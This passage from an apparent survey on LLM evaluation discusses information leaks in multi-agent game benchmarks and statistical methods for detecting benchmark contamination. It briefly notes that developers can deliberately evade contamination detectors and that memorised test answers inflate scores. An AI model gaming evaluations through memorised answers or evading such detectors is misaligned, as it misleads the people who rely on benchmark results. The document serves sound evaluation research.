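Script mode differs from agents mode in two ways, because it reveals both sides' information and has one model write both parts. Mindreaders mode makes only the first change, so the two effects can be separated. Seeing the other side's information added 0.50 points for GPT-3.5, a third of its gap between agents and script mode, and 0.81 for Mixtral, nearly nine tenths of its gap. These differences measure dependence as defined earlier, because the system and the tasks stay the same. The rest of each gap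 came from letting one model write both parts.

In one task, two strangers at a party had to find out whether they had a friend in common without just listing names. The shared friend's name first came up 39% of the way through the conversation in agents mode, but only 13% in script mode. In one script, a character quickly asks about Jacob, the only name on both lists. In a bargaining task, 94% of scripts ended in a deal, against 30% of conversations between separate agents. Mindreaders, which could see the other side's target price, also scored well below script mode, so seeing that price was not enough to close the gap. A single writer apparently tends to make both characters agree.

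Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripts and then ran it in agents mode again. It now closed 93% of its deals but barely improved at finding mutual friends. It had learned to name a friend early without knowing which friend was shared. A student model that copies an oracle can similarly learn to guess confidently at a card it cannot see.

Readers often cannot tell which mode produced a published conversation. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of Generative Agents, a well-known simulated society, to discover that its first version wrote conversations in something close to script mode. They recommend that researchers report what each agent could see.

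### Newer models with private information

Shangguan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Resonant Minds*, made this comparison again with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Their agents infer the partner's beliefs and intentions, draft several replies and pick the one with the best combined rating. With only a private view, these agents beat script mode on some measures of dialogue quality, though script mode still did better at achieving goals. The agents did more work on each reply, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of information.

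Stronger models still have trouble when information is divided among agents. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 160 workplace scenarios in which three to five agents each hold private facts. Agents earn a higher main score for sharing facts with the right colleagues, asking the right questions, working quickly and keeping secrets. GPT-5 scored highest, at 62%. Every condition kept the facts divided, so the score does not measure how much full information would have helped. *Social World Models* (2025) tested several models, including o3, o1 and GPT-4.1. Adding a prediction of the social situation to an agent's prompt helped in most pairings of models but not all.

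Asking an agent about its partner can also reveal whether private information has leaked. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) set up 40 negotiations in which they knew each side's hidden priorities exactly. Agents correctly predicted what their partners believed about them 72.5% of the time, but those beliefs were correct only 51.2% of the time. If the priorities had leaked into the prompts, the beliefs should have been far more accurate.

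### Messages that reach the wrong player

YS and colleagues found a leak in the original SOTOPIA software, which sends all agents the same observation each turn. This does no harm in a conversation between two agents, because each remark is meant for the only other participant. Once a third agent joins, it receives messages it should not see. YS and colleagues added an optional list of recipients to each message and made the software build a separate observation for each agent. A developer who tested only two-agent conversations would have had no reason to notice the problem.

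Players can also give secrets away themselves. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models on 22 social games, including Chameleon. All the players except the Chameleon know a secret word, and each gives a clue that should prove this without revealing the word. If the others catch the Chameleon, it can still guess the word. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the word as a clue, but in 70% and 96% of their games, respectively, they named it in the discussion that followed. In one game, a player explained that "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout" all pointed to rugby.

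When a player had named the secret word during the discussion, a caught Chameleon guessed it in 63% of games, compared with 15% when nobody had named it. The public discussion belongs to the Chameleon's information set, so a Chameleon that uses such a slip still meets the independence condition. An evaluator who saw only the guesses might suspect a software leak and would need to read the discussion to rule it out. The prompt may have encouraged the slips, because it included no warning that the Chameleon could read the players' messages.

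### Separating the players in Werewolf

Werewolf needs more elaborate separation, because its players hold different kinds of secrets and also talk in public. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a version with three werewolves, who know each other's roles, and six players on the good side. The werewolves kill a player each night, and by day the survivors discuss and vote to expel a suspect. The good side wins by eliminating every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they equal the good side in number. Some good players have special powers, such as the seer, who can check one player each night, and the witch, who can poison somebody.

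Only the game engine, the program that applies the rules, holds the full list of roles. Before each decision, the harness builds the player's view:

view = f(public history, this player's private history, who is alive, legal actions).

The harness then *serialises* the view, which means it writes the view out as JSON, a plain-text format. Programs often pass each other references to objects in memory instead, but a player's code could use a reference to the game to find everybody's role, which it can't do with text.

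A player can also leak secrets through its replies, for instance if a werewolf's private reasoning ends up in its public speech. A filter checks each reply before it enters the game. Gao and colleagues report that it caught one attempted leak and that none got past it in 200 games with 11,724 decisions. They also ran 1,138 automated software tests, some of which check the separation between players. Such tests mainly catch leaks that programmers anticipate. A hidden-state replacement test could reveal others, for example by swapping the roles of two players whom a villager cannot tell apart.

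### More wins without a clear cause

Gao and colleagues then tested whether players do better with help in working out the roles. For each player, a separate program estimated the probability of every role the others might have, using only events that this player could observe. The program adjusts its estimates on a log-odds scale, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)):

new log-odds = old log-odds + weight × direction × credibility of the source.

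At the start, a villager knows that three of the eight other players are werewolves, so each has a 37.5% chance of being one. An accusation with a weight of 1 would raise this to 62% if the villager fully trusted the accuser, but only to 50% if the accuser had a credibility of one half. Gao and colleagues set such weights by hand. The resulting beliefs contain no privileged information, because the program derives them from permitted observations.

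The experiment covered 1,080 games, all played by the model deepseek-chat. The main comparison used 200 random seeds, each played once without the beliefs and once with every player receiving them. The good side's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39.0%. With the beliefs, the good side won on 58 seeds where it had lost without them, and lost on 21 where it had won. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 experiments. Gao and colleagues also gave the beliefs to one side at a time.

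| Who received the beliefs | Games | Good side won | Actions matching the beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 200 | 20.5% | |
| good side only | 150 | 25.3% | 37.0% |
| werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 9.2% |
| everybody | 200 | 39.0% | 20.7% |

When everybody had the beliefs, players chose the target that their beliefs ranked highest only about 21% of the time. This casts some doubt on the obvious explanation that the good players learned whom to suspect and voted accordingly. However, the figure is a lower limit on how often players used their beliefs, because beliefs can also influence a player in other ways, such as by ruling out some suspects.

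The werewolves-only result is harder to reconcile with that explanation, because werewolves already know who the werewolves are. When only the werewolves had the beliefs, the good side won 11 percentage points more often than when nobody had them, a difference of more than two standard errors. Better information on the good side cannot explain that gain, because the good side received none. The good side also won 6 points more often than when the beliefs went to the good side instead, but that difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it may be due to chance.

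Perhaps the extra text made the werewolves play worse. The version without beliefs may also have been unusually weak, because its prompt kept the structure designed for beliefs and omitted only their content. Part of the improvement may have come from the witch, who poisoned 22 good players in the games without beliefs and only 4 in the games with them. Even if each of those 18 extra poisonings had lost the good side a game, they would account for only about half of its 37 additional wins. Gao and colleagues also told players more firmly to follow the beliefs, but this produced no reliable improvement.

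A change in wins therefore does not identify the information that caused it. Removing a leak from a prompt raises the same problem, because the edit may also change the prompt's length or emphasis. A better comparison would keep the format and change only the content, for instance by shuffling the names in the beliefs given to players. If the good side still won 39% of its games, the accuracy of the beliefs could not be the reason for the change in wins.

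### Poker with every card revealed afterwards

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, controls what each player sees in its Werewolf and poker matches. The Werewolf software marks every event with the players who may see it, and a central program delivers the event only to them. In poker, each model receives its own cards, the shared cards and the betting. After each hand, the platform reveals both players' cards, even if one of them folded, so that the models can learn each other's habits. A model may use this information in later hands.

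This rule would create a serious leak if a model's history carried over between matches, because the platform replays each series of 100 hands with the seats swapped to reduce luck. A model whose history included the first series would have access to every card in the second. The platform treats each series as independent, so an evaluator should confirm that the history is empty at the start of each one.

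Ten models played 900,000 poker hands in total. The winner, GPT-5.2, gained 0.47 big blinds per hand, more than four times a win rate that would already be considered immense. The ten models' average results add up to almost exactly zero, which is evidence against a scoring error. GPT-5 mini accounts for about two thirds of the losses, so weak opposition could explain the high score without any leak of hidden information.

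### Random maps and private code

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) tested 15 models in a two-player war game with *fog of war*, which hides everything outside the range of a player's own units and buildings. Each of the 54 matches used a new random map, and Ricci keeps the game's source code private so that future models cannot train on it. A model therefore cannot recite a memorised solution for a particular map.

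Neither measure prevents a leak during play. A faulty harness could reveal the whole board on a new map as easily as on an old one, and private code makes such a fault harder for outsiders to find. Ricci partly compensates by offering the code to researchers on request and publishing a recording of every match that shows the full board and the cells each player could see.

The two halves of each map mirror each other, which Ricci did not tell the models. A future model trained on the recordings could learn this and use the deposits on its own side to work out where the enemy's hidden deposits are. New random maps would not prevent this, because they all have the same symmetry.

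Ricci accidentally left two pieces of tactical advice in the prompt, to scout early with a drone and to push tanks into enemy territory. The advice reveals nothing about the enemy's position, but it weakens the evidence that the models discovered those tactics themselves.

The game rejected 295 of the models' 5,258 actions as illegal. About 58% of these involved a cell out of view, a unit that the player did not have, or a target that was not there. Ricci interprets them as failures to keep track of a hidden board. Attacks on absent targets suggest that the player could not see the true position, but the 101 actions involving cells out of view are more ambiguous. A player with leaked information might choose such a cell because it could see an enemy there. Anyone could use the recordings to check whether these actions found hidden enemies more often than earlier sightings could explain.

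## Can statistics show that a model saw the test during training?

A published benchmark uses the same questions for every model, and copies of those questions may be among the web pages that developers collect for training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) predicts that most public tests with answers will eventually end up in commonly used training data. How an evaluator can check for this depends on whether they can inspect the training data, the probabilities the model assigns to pieces of text, or only its answers. These checks test whether the model saw the benchmark during training. Measuring how much remembered answers raised its score takes different experiments.

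### Searching the training data

Anyone who has the training data can search it for the test questions. Most searches look for shared *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) lists the rules that several developers have used. One rule counts a question as contaminated if it shares any 13-gram with the training data. Another requires 70% of the question's 8-grams to appear there.

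Exact matching fails when the wording changes. A question of 20 words contains eight 13-grams, and all eight include the tenth word, so replacing that word with a synonym leaves no match. It also breaks eight of the thirteen 8-grams, so only 38% still match, far below 70%. A translation usually leaves nothing to match, yet a model could learn the answer from either version. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which paraphrases and translations of test questions got past such searches.

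A search can also find matches that don't prove the model saw the test. SQuAD, a reading test, asks about passages from Wikipedia, so a model trained on Wikipedia has seen the passages but not necessarily the questions, as Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) point out in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

Some developers therefore search by meaning as well. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a family of compact models, combines n-gram search with embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. This can catch a paraphrase, but it also turns up different questions on the same topic, so someone has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as overlapping. When the developers removed the overlapping questions, scores on most benchmarks changed by no more than 2.5 points.

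Test creators can put a *canary string*, a long random identifier, in each of a test's files so that developers can find the files with an exact search and leave them out of the training data. The best-known canary belongs to BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models.

An outsider can use a canary too, if the model's probabilities for tokens (the words and parts of words it reads and writes) are available. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) describes a probe that compares log-probabilities. Suppose the evaluator invents 999 random strings in the same format as the real canary, and the model gives the real one a higher probability than any of them. A model that had never encountered the canary would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing this. However, the model may have learned the string from a web page that discussed it without reproducing the test. A low probability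 is also weak evidence that the model didn't see the test, because people often copy questions without the canary.

### Looking for missing surprises

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the training text. An unusually probable text may therefore be one that the model has seen. Shi and colleagues' method, *Min-K% Prob*, looks only at a text's least probable tokens. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model considers very unlikely, and that a text from the training data contains fewer. The score is

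Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum covers the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and E is the number of those tokens. Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 and settled on 20.

The score for a ten-token question then depends on two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.02 and 0.10, the score is (−3.91 − 2.30)/2 = −3.11. If another model assigns probabilities of 0.20 and 0.30 to the same tokens, its score is −1.41. An evaluator using a threshold of −2 would flag only the second model.

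That example also shows why single questions are often too short for this test. If the least likely token were a rare surname, replacing it with a more common one might raise the token's probability from 0.02 to 0.20. The first model's score would then be −1.96, which is above the threshold even though the model has not seen the question. In a text of 256 tokens, the score averages 51 tokens, so the same change would move it by less than 0.05. Shi and colleagues compared texts of 32 to 256 tokens and found the longer ones easier to classify.

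Shi and colleagues measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 on Wikipedia articles, where the unseen texts described events from after the models' training. They also continued training a LLaMA model on text that included 200 inserted examples from each of four benchmarks. The average AUC for detecting those examples was 0.86, but it fell to 0.64 when each training step changed the model a tenth as much.

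The Wikipedia result may partly reflect the choice of articles. Articles about events in 2023 differ from older ones in their dates, names and subjects, so a detector can separate the two groups partly by content. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) reports that tests of this kind perform close to chance once researchers control for such differences.

*Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs* (Mathis, 2025) tested detection methods on mathematics problems that had entered training data in the ordinary way, rather than being inserted artificially. Neither Min-K% Prob nor two other methods reliably separated these problems from unseen ones, and combining the methods helped little.

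Some texts are also easy to predict without having been seen. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% Prob tends to flag unseen texts made up of common words. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, try to correct for this by subtracting a multiple of the model's uncertainty:

corrected score = average surprise − λ × average uncertainty.

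Surprise is the negative log-probability of the actual next token, and uncertainty is the average surprise expected under the model's own probabilities. A lower score, meaning less surprise relative to uncertainty, suggests exposure. Almost any model will predict "America" after "the United States of" with little uncertainty, so a correct prediction there is weaker evidence of exposure than one where many words could have followed. Accounting for uncertainty in this way improved the average AUC by up to 3.5%.

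### Does the model prefer the published order?

Oren and colleagues designed a test that combines weak evidence from many questions. The questions in a benchmark are usually in arbitrary order, so a model that never saw the file should have no tendency to assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one, but a model that memorised the file may.

The evaluator joins all the questions into one long text and calculates the log-probability that the model gives it. The evaluator then shuffles the questions m times and repeats the calculation for each shuffle. This is the permutation test from the hidden-card experiments, with the order of the questions in place of the hidden card. If the published order was itself random and the model never saw it, it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. If j shuffles beat it, it finishes in place j + 1, and the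 chance of finishing at least that high is

p = (j + 1)/(m + 1).

With 99 shuffles, of which two are more probable than the published order, p is 3/100.

With 100 shuffles, p can never fall below 1/101, however much more probable the published order is under the model. Oren and colleagues' second version cuts the file into 50 pieces. For each piece, it subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. It then uses a t-test, a standard test for averages, to check whether the average difference is above zero. This can produce far smaller p-values, but they are approximate.

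Oren and colleagues tried both versions on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which they had trained on text with ten test sets added. The table gives four of the results.

| Test set | Copies in training data | p from ranking | p from pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
| MNLI | 10 | 1/101 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | 1/101 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |

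The statistical test missed every test set that appeared once in the training data and detected every one that appeared at least ten times. In further experiments, it began to detect test sets at around four copies.

Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on eight benchmarks. They found only one clear signal, a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Across several dozen tests, the lowest p-value has to be about that small to count as significant, and they do not treat the result as proof.

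The guarantee against false alarms fails if the published order was not arbitrary. If the questions are numbered, for example, any competent model will assign them a higher probability in numerical order. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 test files in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams, had a meaningful order. As a check, they ran the same statistical tests on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers, and found no significant results on the benchmarks they tried. They ask benchmark authors to shuffle the questions before publication and to say that they have done so, which would remove the doubt.

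The test also checks only whether the model read a file in its published order, so it can miss questions that entered training one at a time, in a different order, or reworded. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) later applied the test to models before and after they were trained to follow instructions, to find out at which stage they were contaminated.

### Does another example help?

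*Contamination Detection via Context* (CoDeC), which Zawalski and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, measures how a model reacts to an extra example. An example from an unseen dataset usually makes the next item easier to predict, because it reveals the format and style. If the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt its recall. The method has four steps:

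1. Calculate the average log-probability of the tokens in an item x.
2. Put another item from the same dataset in front of x and calculate the average for x again.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second to get Δ(x).
4. Repeat this for every item, and report the share for which Δ(x) is negative.

If the extra example lowers the model's confidence in 18 of 100 items, the score is 18%. Zawalski and colleagues found that 100 items are enough for a stable score.

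Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data, using datasets the models had trained on and datasets published after their training. CoDeC separated the two kinds almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% Prob. These figures measure how well each method classifies whole datasets rather than single questions. When the researchers trained models further on a dataset, its CoDeC score always rose above 90%.

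The scores also rise for material that the model never saw. A model trained further on some MMLU questions also had a high CoDeC score on the others. CoDeC evidently responds to familiarity with a dataset's style as well as to memory of its items. That can be an advantage, because a developer cannot avoid a high score just by rewording the test. But a model can know an exam's style without knowing the answers, and it might have learned that style from legitimate practice questions.

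Zawalski and colleagues say that a high score does not prove that the dataset was in the training data. They treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but very varied ones can reach 60% because a random example from them barely helps the model with the next item.

### When only the answers are available

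Many companies offer access to a model without revealing its token probabilities, but an evaluator can still give the model the start of a test question and ask for the rest. If the model reproduces a long and unusual ending word for word, it has probably seen the question. *How Much Is Left Matters* describes several such completion tests. One compares the completions from two prompts, only one of which names the benchmark, and another measures how much of the original wording the completion shares.

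These tests produce both false positives and false negatives. A model can supply the obvious ending to "Anna had nine apples and gave away four. How many apples does she" without having seen the question. *How Much Is Left Matters* cites evidence that models can complete texts word for word even when they never trained on them. A model may also have learned the answer to a question without memorising its wording, so failing to complete the question does not show that the model never saw it.

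Another approach measures how much a model's answers vary when the evaluator asks the same question repeatedly. A model that recites a memorised solution should give nearly the same text each time, but a model that can answer the question easily may do so too. *Generalization or Memorization* (2024) introduced a method of this kind, CDD, and concluded that ChatGPT had probably seen HumanEval, a set of programming problems. CDD was one of the methods that failed on Mathis's mathematics problems.

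### Deciding which questions to discard

If only some of the questions leaked, an evaluator may want to discard those and keep the rest. Suppose a model has seen 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, and the evaluator flags every question with a p-value of at most 0.05. The evaluator will flag about 45 of the 900 unseen questions by chance. If the evaluator also flags 60 of the seen questions, about 43% of the flagged questions will be false alarms.

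The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions. The standard way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The evaluator chooses a target rate q, sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which

kth smallest p-value ≤ k × q/N.

The evaluator then flags the k questions with the smallest p-values. Suppose there are ten questions, the target is 5%, and the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.006, 0.012, 0.045 and 0.048. Their limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. The procedure flags three questions, whereas a simple 5% limit would flag five.

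A p-value for a single question can come from a ranking, as in the ordering test. The evaluator scores n comparison questions that the model cannot have seen, and counts how many of them look at least as familiar as the suspect question:

p = (that number + 1)/(n + 1).

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) uses p-values of this type to limit the rate of false identifications among the texts it selects (the false discovery rate). *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) cites a newer method, FTD (Zhang et al., 2026), that also controls this rate.

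Such guarantees limit false alarms but not misses. If a model saw 100 of the benchmark's questions during training, a weak detector may correctly flag three and leave the other 97 in the benchmark. The p-values are also wrong if the comparison questions differ from the suspect ones in style or difficulty.

If an evaluator comparing several models filters the questions separately for each one, the models will take different tests, and some tests might be easier than others. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, 2026) addresses this by selecting questions for all the models together.

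### A trial with known answers

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried three leading methods on 25 models, mostly in cases where the researchers knew what the model had trained on. Only 201 of 335 results were correct, or 60%. One of the methods was CoDeC. The others come from the *dataset inference* family, which combines many membership scores, such as Min-K% Prob, into a single test of a whole dataset:

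- LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect dataset with a similar one that the model has not seen.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does the same when no such dataset exists, by having a language model write one.

One trial used OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training data. Many benchmarks have both training questions, which developers may use freely, and separate test questions. OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not on its test questions, nor on either part of MMLU or of DROP, a reading test. Three benchmarks with two parts each, tried on three sizes of the model, made 18 cases. The right answer was "seen" in only three, the GSM8K training questions at each model size.

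Answering "not seen" every time would have got 15 cases right. LLM Dataset Inference got 12 right, and produced six false alarms by flagging the training questions of all three benchmarks. CoDeC got nine right. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference got 13 right, but could not run on the GSM8K test questions because there were too few.

CoDeC separated whole datasets almost perfectly when Zawalski and colleagues compared datasets from different sources. It did poorly in this trial because it had to distinguish two parts of the same benchmark, and those parts get similar scores because they share a style.

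### How distribution shift produces false alarms

*Distribution shift* means that the suspect texts and the comparison texts differ in some way other than whether the model saw them during training. The researchers who ran the trial suggest that it may have caused LLM Dataset Inference's false alarms. Benchmark creators may write or select their training and test questions differently, and the method can wrongly count this difference as evidence of training.

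Suppose a model has seen neither of two sets of 1,000 questions, but one set uses more common words. The model gives tokens in that set an average log-probability of −2.0, compared with −2.1 in the other. If the per-question average has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each set, the difference is about 4.5 standard errors. With 10,000 questions in each set, it would be about 14. More data makes this false alarm look more certain because the difference comes from the choice of words, not from chance.

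Before using the model at all, evaluators can train a simple classifier to tell the seen and unseen texts apart from the text alone. If it succeeds, the comparison is unfair. Shihab and colleagues require this check for a valid audit, and six of their own early comparisons failed it because the seen and unseen texts came from different collections.

The same check explains why Post-Hoc Dataset Inference often gave wrong results in an experiment on sets of 2,000 texts. A classifier could tell the real texts from the machine-written ones with an AUC of 0.78 or more without using the model under investigation, and only 12 of the method's 32 results were correct. When the researchers used better imitations, from a generator trained on far more text, the classifier's AUC fell to around 0.55 and the number of correct results rose to 23. Few benchmarks contain enough text to train such a generator.

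A false alarm can also arise when a benchmark's training and test questions are very similar. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) warns that training a model on the training questions may raise the probability it assigns to the unseen test questions. A method that relies on these probabilities might then report that the test had leaked.

### What "no evidence of contamination" means

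A detector that finds nothing may have examined a clean model, or it may have been too weak to find the contamination. Shihab and colleagues give a formula for telling these cases apart. Let α be the share of the benchmark's questions that the model has seen. Let e be the difference between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations of the unseen scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting the contamination, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the evaluator needs roughly

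number of questions = (2.49/(α × e))².

An evaluator can estimate e from questions whose status is known. The table uses e = 0.5, which would be a moderate signal.

| Share of questions seen | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25 |
| 10% | about 2,500 |
| 1% | about 250,000 |

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and an evaluator using this detector could not expect to notice contamination of less than about 14% of them. A report of "no evidence" would mean only that the model had probably not seen much more than 14% of the questions.

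The formula is an approximation that works badly when it recommends few questions. In Shihab and colleagues' direct trials, the recommended number fell short of the target accuracy in all nine cases. Their simulations of the actual test were more successful, giving cautious recommendations and sometimes none.

The strength of the signal also depends on the form in which the questions appeared in training. When Shihab and colleagues added test questions to a small model's training data, exact copies left the strongest signal, paraphrases a weaker one, and copies with reordered words the weakest. An audit that can detect exact copies may therefore have little chance of detecting paraphrases.

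### Models trained further with reinforcement learning

Researchers developed most of these methods for models that had only learned to predict text. Developers now train many models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. This extra training can weaken the traces of earlier exposure to the test.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested whether detectors can tell that a model saw test questions during training. It exposed models to a random half of a benchmark's questions, then ran ten detectors on both halves. Because the split was random, distribution shift could not explain the results. Reinforcement learning hid contamination that had occurred earlier in training. *How Much Is Left Matters* adds that when models that could already reason at length were trained on worked solutions to test questions, detectors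 performed close to chance.

Developers can deliberately evade detectors, so a clean result is weak evidence that a model with an undisclosed training history did not see the test.

### Published training data or outside tests?

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* concludes that statistics cannot yet replace *data provenance*, a public record of what a model trained on. The trial supports this, because the researchers could check the detectors' answers only where they already knew whether the model had trained on the test. For a model like OLMo 2, anyone can look up whether a benchmark is in the training data, so no p-value is needed and a difference in style between two sets of questions cannot cause a false alarm.

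Oren and colleagues argue for tests that do not need a developer's cooperation. Many developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders must trust the developer's own search for test material, which may contain a bug or cover only a few benchmarks. Some developers have released models without reporting any search. When the training data is secret, statistics are the only evidence that outsiders can gather themselves.

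Shi and colleagues mention a compromise proposed by other researchers, in which developers would release a tool that checks whether a given text was in the training data. Outsiders could then look up a test question without seeing the rest of the data. The tool would find exact copies, but it would miss paraphrases unless it also searched by meaning. A search through fully published data would have the same limitation.

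Without a lookup tool, comparing models can at least suggest where to investigate. When the reliability researchers tested three companies' model families on the training questions of GSM8K, LLM Dataset Inference flagged every family except Google's Gemma 3. They inferred that Gemma 3 had probably not trained on those questions, but they could not check because none of the companies fully discloses its training data.

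Dates can sometimes show, without statistics, that a model did not see the test, because it cannot have trained on questions written after its training ended. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that every audit record the time between the benchmark's release and the end of the model's training. This evidence no longer holds once the developer trains a new version, because the training data could then include the questions.

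## How much of a score depends on remembered answers?

A model that saw a test question during training might have answered it correctly anyway. Suppose a model has seen 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions and gets 95 of those right, when it would have got 80 right without having seen them. Exposure has then added 15 correct answers, or 1.5 points. In general,

gain from exposure = share of questions seen × (accuracy on them with exposure − accuracy without it).

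Statistical detectors provide evidence only about what share of the test questions a model has seen. Having seen those questions adds almost nothing to the score if the model finds them easy, but it can add as much as their entire share of the test if the model could never have solved them otherwise.

Sometimes a model can get nearly its whole score from memory. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) examines a life-science benchmark in which a model reads a dossier of evidence and predicts whether a line of clinical research advanced. The researchers removed the dossier and asked the model for the recorded outcome instead of a prediction. When the model gave a definite answer, it was right 83.6% of the time, about one percentage point from its accuracy when predicting, and its answers in the two tasks agreed 93.7% of the time. Two sets of yes-or-no answers with that accuracy and unrelated errors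 would agree less than three quarters of the time, so most of the mistakes must have been the same in both tasks.

The number of research programmes the model recalled for each item also rose with the number in the source database, even among items of similar prominence. The model might have been guessing from general biological knowledge in both tasks, but that knowledge would be less likely to supply this detail.

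### Comparing old questions with fresh ones

Evaluators usually estimate how much a model's score depends on remembered answers by taking its score on old questions and subtracting its score on new ones, written after its training ended. The score on the new questions is used to estimate how the model would have done on the old ones if it hadn't seen them before, which is reasonable only if the two sets are equally difficult.

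Earlier comparisons often failed to control for other differences between the questions, such as difficulty. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), as described in Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), split two sets of programming problems by how closely each problem resembled text in the training data. They found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the most and least similar problems. Difficulty may explain some of this, because a problem that resembles a lot of public code is probably routine. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to a 2024 benchmark that used one set of questions for real documents and another for invented ones. Differences between the two sets could explain the whole gap it reported.

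An evaluator can estimate the difference in difficulty between the two sets by testing a reference model that could not have seen either, such as one whose training ended before the old questions were published. Suppose each set has 500 questions.

| | Old questions | Fresh questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| model under test | 84% | 71% | 13 points |
| reference model | 66% | 58% | 8 points |

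The reference model has no answers to remember, so its 8 points suggest that the old questions are easier. The corrected estimate is

(84 − 71) − (66 − 58) = 5 points.

Without the correction, an evaluator would have attributed more than twice as many points to memory. If the four scores vary independently, the 5-point estimate has a standard error of about 4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 questions in each set, the standard error would fall to about 1.3 points.

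The correction also assumes that easier questions raise both models' scores by the same number of points. A strong model has less room to improve, so it may be more realistic to assume an equal shift in log-odds, the scale used earlier for beliefs in Werewolf. On that scale, a shift equal to the reference model's gain on the old questions would raise the tested model's score from 71% to 77.5%. That leaves 6.5 points to attribute to memory instead of 5.

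A reference model can also make the old questions look easier or harder than they are. If the fresh questions concern recent events, an older model will do badly on them for lack of knowledge, and the old questions will look too easy by comparison. If the benchmark's designers removed every question the reference model could answer, the old questions will look too hard, so the correction will be too small and the evaluator will attribute too much of the score to memory.

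### Rewriting the question

Comparing each old question with a rewritten version of itself removes most differences in subject and style. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes what two kinds of rewrite should reveal.

| Rewrite | Correct answer | A model that reasons | A model that recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| new wording, same meaning | unchanged | still gives it | may fail |
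| small change of meaning | different | gives the new answer | may give the old answer |

Paraphrased questions are easy to write, but scores on them are hard to interpret. A model may still give a memorised answer when the question is reworded, and a clumsy rewrite may lower the score even if the model hasn't memorised the answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also tests questions that describe their subject indirectly instead of naming it. The model must first identify the subject, so a lower score on these questions need not mean that the original score came from memory.

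*Reveree* (2026) paraphrased security puzzles in which an agent takes a program apart to find a hidden flag. The researchers renamed the puzzles each model had solved, reworded the descriptions by hand, and ran the agents again. The agents still solved most of them. Models could recall flags from the descriptions alone in one collection, picoCTF, but showed little recall in another, NYU-CTF.

The loss in such an experiment can overstate the role of memory because the experiment retests only puzzles the agent has already solved. An agent that solves each puzzle half the time will fail about half of the puzzles it solved on a second attempt, even if the wording stays the same. The evaluator should therefore also rerun the unchanged puzzles and count only the additional loss on the changed ones.

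### When the correct answer changes

Rewrites that change the correct answer give more direct evidence. Suppose an evaluator takes a question about how many pencils are in 12 boxes of 8 and changes the 12 to 13, so the correct answer changes from 96 to 104. A model that still answers 96 has probably remembered either the old answer or the old question, because an arithmetic mistake would rarely produce that number.

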